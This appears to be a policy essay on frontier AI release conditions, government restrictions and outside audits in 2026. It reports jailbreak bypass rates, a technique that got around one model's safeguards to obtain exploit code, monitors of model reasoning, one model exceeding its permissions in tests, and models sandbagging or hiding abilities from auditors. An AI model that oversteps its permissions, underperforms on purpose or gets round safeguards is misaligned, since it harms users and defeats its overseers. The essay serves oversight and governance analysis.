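Competitors' behaviour can also affect the standard. Google considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI can lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. If every company reasoned this way, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger but don't remove it, because OpenAI could meet the last condition by being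 only slightly more protective than a rival with very weak safeguards.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that if the company lacked a significant lead over a competitor, it would no longer pause.

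Anthropic argues that a company pausing alone would let developers with weaker protections set the pace of development. If a rival develops the same dangerous ability a few months later, the pause may only briefly delay the harm, while the more careful company loses influence. The argument depends on how close rivals are and how much worse their safeguards would be. It is much weaker if rivals would also slow down, or if the pausing company's own research speeds them up.

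Transformer called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The main objection is that the new policy allows Anthropic to continue when pausing would hurt its business, which is when the pledge was most valuable. Leading developers often release comparable models within weeks of each other, so a company may rarely have a significant lead. Anthropic also judges its own lead, partly from private information, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the policy required a pause.

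The old pledge had a weakness too, because a company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to find that the model hasn't crossed it. The new policy reduces that incentive and adds the approvals in the table, but it drops a promise that outsiders could have held the company to.

Meta, like Anthropic, softened its wording. Its change log records that in April 2026 it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its critical threshold, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at its high threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, paused some of its training for two weeks that summer without waiting for its rivals. This shows that a leading company can withstand a short pause, though a six-month pause would be a much harder test.

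Common rules could make it easier for developers to pause. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass.

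### GPT-6 Astra: from a possible threshold to release

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments.

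Before it was certain, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. By 18 August it had completed the two-week pause in part of its training, but many tasks had not yet moved to more secure systems. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

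On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

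OpenAI identified two routes to severe harm. To stop malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers, and investigated suspicious use afterwards. It also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. To stop Astra from acting without permission, it added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these checks could also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity.

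In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would get past them at least once in 20 attempts about 83% of the time. Classifiers and account checks would have to stop the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. Monitoring is also limited because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, according to Astra's release note.

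On 3 September OpenAI released Astra but limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to the small group of testers. The company's framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, but in its 1 September post OpenAI did not name the person or committee that made it. It wrote only that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models, which was to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August it paused some of the work and continued the rest under new controls. OpenAI can argue that Astra was not yet officially Critical and that the controls were ready by the time it was. But the framework's examples of adequate safeguards apply only to High models, and OpenAI still linked to that version on 1 September. It had earlier expected to update the framework before any of its models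 reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to Critical models. Outsiders therefore had no published standard to compare the new controls with.

Outsiders could check some parts of OpenAI's decision. AISI and Apollo Research tested the model before release, and users could later try to break the safeguards on the public version. But the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of which internal work it had paused and whether the remaining work met the new requirements.

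### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: one model, two levels of safeguard

In September, Anthropic similarly released Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for special access programmes. It could not be sure whether the underlying model had crossed CB-1, its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, so it applied safeguards as a precaution. Offering Mythos separately lets Anthropic serve researchers and security professionals whose legitimate work Fable's extra safeguards would block.

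The arrangement has two weak points. A successful jailbreak could give a Fable user some of the help reserved for Mythos users, and a careless access decision could give Mythos to someone who shouldn't have it. Anthropic has to test both the safeguards and the vetting, since good results for one don't show that the other works.

Anthropic made the decision itself and chooses who gets access to Mythos. Outsiders can attack Fable's safeguards because Fable is public, but to check the conditions on Mythos they would need to know whom Anthropic has admitted and rejected, what it verified about them, and whether it has removed anyone for misuse. An auditor could examine those records without publishing customers' names.

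### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that did not happen

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because in internal tests it sometimes did things that its instructions or permissions didn't allow.

Limiting the release to trusted customers would not have solved this problem, because a model that exceeds its permissions can cause harm even when its user is honest. OpenAI could have kept the model in a closed environment or required approval for each action, but either would have made it much less useful as an agent. Delaying the release until the model behaved more reliably was a reasonable choice.

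OpenAI made the decision itself. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had not released the model, but they could not check why. They had no product to test, and California requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. "Not reliably" could mean one failure in ten tasks or one in ten thousand. A company can also use an unreleased model internally, where a tendency to exceed permissions is dangerous too.

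OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI published both models' results on the test that led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, readers could see how much had changed and what failure rate the company was willing to accept.

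## When a government sets the conditions

A government can also limit who may use a model. The US government did so twice within two weeks in June 2026, once by legal order against Anthropic and once by a request to OpenAI. Outsiders still need to know which finding led to the condition and what would end it, but both are harder to find out because officials can classify the evidence.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

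President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

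- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days in the second item end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. A developer could give a model to the government on 1 March, to partners on 31 March and to everyone else in July and still follow the order's text. News reports often shorten this item. For example, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes access "for up to 30 days before release".

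The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Section 3 of the order, which contains these provisions, does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This promise is limited, because another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that thought the voluntary review had become compulsory could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

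An earlier draft called for 90 days of access, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. He also wrote that the order would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to every new version, but the text contains no such limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order doesn't define a covered model, and that the framework could miss important models if major developers declined to take part.

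### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by early August. An unnamed White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

The public knows little about the tests, and that information also comes from an unnamed official. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*, the tests check whether a model can find software vulnerabilities, break into outside networks or do other things useful in a cyberattack. The White House had not disclosed the testing standards, what counts as failure, or whether a company that declined would face consequences.

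CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers. In mid-November MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, still described the framework only by what the June order had asked for. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the text was still secret.

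The secrecy helps companies that have read the rules, because they can plan releases around them, while others may not know whether their models are covered. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

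Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model with two levels of safeguard. Mythos went only to a small group of cyber defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), who was sending Fable a test message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

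The legal basis was export control, which governments use to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive, and describes it as the first known American use of export-control authority of this kind. Anthropic says the letter cited national security but did not explain the specific concern, and that officials gave the company only verbal evidence.

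Most of what the public knows about the reason comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit.

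If those results are right, the report did not show that Fable gave attackers anything new. It could still have been a warning, since a method that works on a harmless task may also work on a dangerous one. Anthropic argues that this bypass was narrow and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can read only one side.

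The condition was also a poor fit for the finding. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, but the directive would have let American criminals keep using the model. Such users lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from the users the directive barred. Anthropic also had to withdraw Mythos from the cyber defenders it had chosen, although the reported method concerned Fable's safeguards.

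Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier that Anthropic says blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos for a set of American organisations. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added the safeguards. Fable returned the next day.

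It isn't clear what persuaded the government to lift the controls. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the government, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the new classifier may not have been decisive. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government: more early access to models and safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. The company did not describe them as conditions for lifting the controls, and some continued earlier work. But without a published decision, outsiders can't rule out that they were.

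The missing reasons matter more because the government was already in conflict with Anthropic. In February, after a dispute over the use of Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Two courts later ruled differently on that label, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. None of this shows that the export controls were retaliation, but a written explanation, with the evidence officials relied on, would have helped the government answer that suspicion.

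### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and that it limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI cited no legal order for this limit, and it told the government which partners were taking part.

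Accounts differ on how much control the government had. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) went further, citing two unnamed people who claimed the administration was deciding which companies could use future models. A White House official, also unnamed, denied to CNBC that the government approved private companies' releases. OpenAI's post confirms the request and the sharing of partners' participation, but not that officials could reject a customer.

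OpenAI did not report the government's reason. It said it favoured a phased release because GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models, was better at cybersecurity than its predecessors, and because tests could not capture every way people might combine it with other tools. OpenAI judged that Sol had not crossed the company's Critical threshold. The company might therefore have released the model in stages anyway, though perhaps more quickly or to more customers.

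OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process the "long-term default" because the process kept the models from users and defenders who needed them. But it accepted the limits because it considered them the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the restricted stage lasted about two weeks. OpenAI's announcement did not name a test that would end this stage, so customers could not tell what the government was waiting for.

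### Is this licensing?

Some critics argue that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written during the restrictions by a former Trump White House staff member, calls the order a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The author accepts that the security concerns are serious, but objects that nobody knows what a company must do to get approval. Delay is expensive because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Limiting access also gives the most powerful technology to groups that already have power, including the government.

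The administration describes the arrangement as voluntary. According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

The Fable case supports the critics on the central point. Anthropic had no choice about complying, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick himself wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. However, the government acted after the release and under a different legal power. The case therefore shows that a voluntary framework gives a company little protection if officials can use another law, but not that the order's own framework is compulsory.

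GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request. But the request came while its main competitor's best models were offline by government order, so OpenAI would have had good reason to worry about the consequences of refusing. De Mooy, a policy consultant, suspects that laboratories complied because resisting would have been worse for them.

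The government allowed Fable to return on 1 July and ended the limits on GPT-5.6 about two weeks after they began, both before the agencies had finished the framework. The critics' prediction was therefore too pessimistic. Hyperdimensional had expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. Allowing releases without a published standard is better for the companies than an indefinite ban, but it gives the next developer little to go on.

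Sacks's assurance about incremental versions is difficult to test for the same reason. The number 5.6 looks like a small update to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI described the model as a "broader step change in capabilities". Without a published threshold, a developer can't know in advance whether such a model will count as incremental.

Others accept government review but want rules for it. Anthropic objected to the directive but supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. De Mooy wants unclassified triggers, written reasons, appeals, regular public statistics, and a maximum review period after which the developer may release the model. She points out that export-control rules have long included public limits, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

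Her proposals would have affected the two cases differently. A 30-day limit would not have shortened either restriction, because both ended sooner, but customers would have known the latest date for a decision. With a published threshold for cyber ability, OpenAI might have known to expect a review. The threshold would have helped Anthropic less, because the government already knew what its model could do. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the directive came after a new way around them was found. A useful trigger must therefore cover safeguard failures as well as model abilities.

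The main objection to automatic release is that a dangerous model could reach the public because an agency was short of staff. De Mooy would let the government continue a restriction if it cited a legal power and gave its reasons. This is a reasonable compromise, although an overworked agency might renew every restriction by giving the same standard reasons.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It recommends adding federally funded research centres as assessors and publishing criteria for trusted partners. The centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they work under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent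 of the companies than of the government.

### A proposed American law and a European power

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would make NSA review mandatory before a developer first releases a covered model or deploys a substantially modified one. The developer would have to provide the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for chemical, biological and radiological risks as well as cyber capabilities.

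The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review.

The bill would replace informal pressure of the kind OpenAI faced with a legal duty and a deadline. But the deadline would limit only the length of the review. The NSA could finish on time and still recommend changes so vague or expensive that the developer couldn't release the model. The bill would have helped Anthropic less, because the problem with Fable was discovered after release. Unless Congress also set rules for emergency withdrawals, the government could use export controls again.

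The bill went to two House committees. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could introduce it again.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model after its release. The act uses the word "request", but a developer that refuses risks a fine. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a formal dialogue with the developer and make the safeguards offered there legally binding.

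Under the European rules, developers have procedural rights that Anthropic lacked in June. The Commission must give the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, it must also give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts. Anthropic could have used that time to show that weaker models produced the same results. But the act sets no numerical threshold for a recall and no date on which one must end, so even a developer that knew the grounds for a recall could be left not knowing when it could bring the model back.

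### What makes a government condition checkable

Even if both June restrictions were justified, outsiders had no way to confirm it. A government can fix this without publishing its most sensitive evidence if each condition has five parts.

The first is a published trigger that covers both what a model can do and how its safeguards can fail. It lets a developer predict a restriction and lets others ask why the government treated two similar models differently. With a time limit, officials must make a new decision to continue the restriction. They should give their reasons in writing and connect the evidence to the people or functions they have restricted. If officials had done this with Fable, they would have had to explain why nationality mattered.

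The condition also needs a test for lifting it, agreed before anyone knows the result. Otherwise the developer may fix the original problem and find that officials want something else. Finally, the developer needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the officials who imposed the condition. Ordinary lawsuits may not be enough, because the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department's usual authority for export controls, exempts most decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. That is the main law under which US courts review agencies' decisions, and a judge struck down one of the defence department's actions against Anthropic in August partly because it violated that law.

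For the invented model that finds unknown software flaws, a government order with all five parts could read:

> From 9 July, the developer may offer the full version only to the forty firms it has already vetted. We impose this limit under the Model Security Act because the model exploited unknown flaws in 15% of test programs, above our published threshold of 10%, and because our testers opened an account with a false identity. The limit ends on 8 August unless we renew it and give new written reasons. We will lift it sooner if independent testers fail to open an account in 200 attempts. The developer may appeal within five days to a panel outside this agency, which must decide within ten. We are withholding the method our testers used.

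The act is also invented. Under the formula for tests without failures, 200 unsuccessful attempts would put the success rate of similar attacks below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. A critic could argue that this standard is too lenient for such a dangerous model, or that 10% is the wrong threshold. Panel members may need security clearances to examine the withheld method, but the public can see that the restriction exists, what it covers and when it is due to end.

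## Deciding what an outside audit should cover

A deployment condition protects people only while it is being met, and outsiders usually can't see whether it is. An outside auditor can find out and tell them. But people use the word "audit" for several kinds of work, and an auditor who does one kind well may learn nothing about the questions the other kinds address. The company and the auditor therefore need to agree at the start which question the audit should answer, and tell readers which one they chose.

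### Five questions about one claim

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical flaw-finding model writes in its release safety note that "the classifier blocks the listed requests", and the list contains 500 requests for help with attacks. An auditor could ask five questions about that claim.

| Kind of audit | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing the model** | How much harm could the model do if the classifier failed? | Tests of the model with the classifier off |
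| **Testing the safeguard** | Does the classifier stop a determined attacker? | The auditor's own attacks, including reworded requests and tasks split into parts |
| **Verifying the statement** | Did the classifier block the listed requests? | The list, the original test logs and a repeat of some of the tests |
| **Checking the condition** | Is the classifier on wherever it should be? | Settings and change records for every product, and the list of exempt customers |
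| **Reviewing the decision** | Was it reasonable to rely on the classifier? | Minutes, internal objections and interviews with the people who decided |

The answers can differ. The logs might show that the classifier blocked all 500 requests, which would make the statement true. The auditor might then reword the requests and get 60 of them through. The change records might show that an engineer switched the classifier off in the mobile app for eleven days. The minutes might show that the executives who approved the release saw only the result for the original list. If the company had hired the auditor only to verify the statement, the public would have read that an independent auditor had confirmed it.

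Developers give outsiders different jobs. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how its member companies use them. Some outsiders confirm the developer's own tests, some examine its safety claims with their own methods, and some supply expertise that the developer lacks. A biologist who helps a company design an internal test does useful work but doesn't give the public an independent check. Readers of a note that mentions "outside experts" should find out which of these jobs the experts did.

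According to the report, confirmation has limits. Someone who reviews only the design of a test can't discover that staff ran it wrongly, and someone who reviews the reasoning behind a release relies on documents about how the safeguards should work. However, the Forum represents developers, and it recommends outside assessment "where appropriate". Its report doesn't cover wider auditing or compliance with regulation, so it offers little help with checking whether a condition still holds after launch.

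### Auditing the company as well as the product

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should judge the company as a whole. The lead author works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and his co-authors come from more than 20 other organisations. Some of these, including METR and Apollo Research, test models and could gain work from the proposal, but they also know from experience what evaluators don't get to see.

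They mainly argue that an auditor can assess a product correctly and still misjudge the company's risks. The audited model may not be the riskiest one, since developers also run internal versions with broader permissions. Staff may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful task in one chat may complete it when the task is split across several. A company may also protect its public product well but secure the model's weights poorly, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without the product's classifier.

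The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this argument, because it came from an internal evaluation. An auditor who examined only the public products in June could have correctly approved them and still missed the danger.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters because computing power that a company can't account for may mean it has a model it hasn't shown the auditor. Governance includes who makes decisions and what pressures they face. An auditor who knows who wrote a risk assessment, and what that person stood to gain, can better judge how far to trust it.

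However, a wider audit spreads the same staff more thinly. Auditors may end up reading policies instead of examining live systems, because policies are easier to obtain. According to the paper, individual audits can be narrow if other audits cover the rest and each report puts its findings in context. For the invented model, even one sentence would help: "We examined the public version but not the versions that employees use."

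### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can justify, because audits differ so much in depth. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; some internal information about it | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between policy and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
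| **AAL-2: moderate** | Months | Part of the model's inner workings, test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3: high** | Several years | All models, training data and safety discussions, with authority to examine anything | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
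| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The level describes the strength of the evidence, so an auditor could also conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

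In January 2026 the authors called AAL-1 the "peak of current practices in AI". They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at that level, while most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. METR's later test of Claude Opus 5.5 fits AAL-1 at best, because it was short and didn't cover compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. The four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November get internal records, as AAL-2 requires, but AAL-2 also requires months of work and repeated tests.

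The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. This seems affordable, since a $1 million audit would cost even a company just over California's revenue threshold only about 0.2% of its annual revenue. Getting access and qualified staff is probably harder than paying for the audit.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are better at finding mistakes than fraud. A dishonest company could give auditors a well-protected model and secretly run another without safeguards. More tests of the model they were given would never reveal the hidden one. To rule this out, auditors must account for all of the company's computing power and check that nobody has altered the records. This is why AAL-4 includes hardware tests and rewards for whistleblowers.

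Most customers don't need the certainty of an AAL-4 audit. But the authors have in mind uses such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, in which each government would expect the other to exploit any gap and would have little use for an audit that assumes honesty. The authors agree that nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, and suggest that the methods might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

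A single level can also hide an uneven audit. An auditor might have full access to a model for only two weeks, or spend a year reading the company's own summaries. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which concerns AI agents, proposes separate grades for who controls the auditor, whether the auditor relies on the same AI system it is checking, and how easily someone could tamper with the evidence undetected. The auditor would report the weakest grade. This scheme would be a useful addition to the AALs, especially as auditors start to use AI models to read logs.

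### When to audit

An audit before release is the best chance to stop a dangerous launch, but it is often rushed. Apollo, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The auditor also can't observe real customers and attackers, and the developer may change the model before launch. After release, auditors can examine the actual product and how people misuse it, but some harm may already have happened, and the developer can't withdraw weights it has published.

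A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who approves releases or how staff report concerns. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its law. But a developer can release several models within a year. An auditor who finished work on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would have missed Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 by the end of October.

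Continuous monitoring can detect a changed setting within hours, but only if someone thought to measure that setting. It won't detect that employees have become afraid to object to a release. It also depends on data from the company's own systems, which the auditor must either trust or verify.

Brundage and colleagues would base the timing of each check on how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the product's settings continuously. Each conclusion would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true. For the invented model, the auditor could write that its approval applies to the version and classifier of 2 July and ends if the company materially changes either.

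A company's own auditors could check its work for some of the time between outside audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out options from annual reviews to continuous auditing, covering models, security and the board's oversight. Internal auditors know the systems well and can start quickly, but they work for the company they are checking, so Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audits enough on their own.

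### Harm before release

Even a careful release audit can come too late. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September 2026 was still in training, so a release audit would have started after the incident. If OpenAI had abandoned the model, the audit might never have happened.

The remedy is to audit earlier steps as well. For example, an outside auditor could examine OpenAI's own safety review before employees get access to a model. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* defines audits broadly enough to include this. Its "deployment audits" assess the risk of letting any group use a system, including the developer's own employees, and its "training design audits" cover the training data, computing power and experiments.

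An auditor can't approve every experiment, since a model changes throughout its training and a large company may run many experiments at once. It makes more sense to audit the environments in which models run, because one faulty network setting can expose every model that uses it. For example, the auditor could place a harmless program in a sandbox, have it try to contact an outside server, and measure how long staff take to notice and stop it. This would test the network controls, the alerts and the people on call together.

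*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that most evaluators have not been able to examine developers' live internal systems, and describes a METR pilot in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of frontier AI. Developers can reasonably object that waiting for approval at every stage would slow their research. A compromise would be to let auditors observe most internal work without the power to delay it, and to require an audit before internal deployment only when a model may have reached a capability threshold. Some harm could still happen while the auditors watched, but they would be better able to find the cause and check that the company had fixed it.

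### What auditors need to see

Deeper access lets auditors answer harder questions but exposes more of the company's secrets.

| Form of access | What the auditor can examine | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Public interface** | What ordinary users can get, and how easily they bypass the safeguards | Someone spreads a new jailbreak or uses the answers to train a copy of the model |
| **Version without safeguards** | The most harm the model could do | A criminal steals the auditor's login and gets dangerous help |
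| **Model's inner workings** | Signs that the model hides abilities or underperforms on purpose | Someone steals the weights |
| **Permission to change the model** | How easily further training removes its refusals | Someone plants a hidden flaw in the model |
| **Training records** | Whether the developer's account of how it built the model is accurate | A competitor learns how to build a similar model |
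| **Internal documents and test results** | What staff knew, and whether they followed company policy | Attackers learn of weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed |

Many of these risks appear in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The framework draws on consultations with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and elsewhere, and uses three access levels. At AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. AL2, or grey-box access, adds some of the model's inner workings and more detailed documents. AL3, or white-box access, adds access to the weights, training data and full documentation. These levels differ from the AALs, which grade confidence. An auditor with AL3 access for one week could still reach only limited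 assurance.

The authors rate how much each form of access contributes to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. Permission to change a model carries the highest risk overall. Even AL1 carries some risk, because a patient user can collect enough answers to imitate parts of the model. Stolen logins and accounts that stay open after an audit make every other risk worse, so some of the most useful precautions are ordinary, such as logins that expire automatically. To protect weights, the authors suggest secure computing environments from which nobody can export data.

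In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a file-sharing network. That leak is a good reason not to hand out copies, but a weaker one for refusing access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Google supported the RUSI project, and developers have an interest in stressing leaks, but the authors argue against blanket restrictions. They acknowledge that their ratings are only indicative, that some of the threats are theoretical, and that their real examples don't necessarily involve evaluators.

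The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. This is a sound security principle, but if the developer alone decides what is necessary, an auditor may never find a problem that the developer hasn't thought of. The five questions are a fairer way to decide. An auditor checking that a classifier is on needs change records, not the weights, but one checking whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests may need access to the model's internals.

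If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. They also want a secure test environment where the auditor can't take out the company's secrets and the company can't watch the tests and train its model to pass them. The privacy group OpenMined has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models outside real products.

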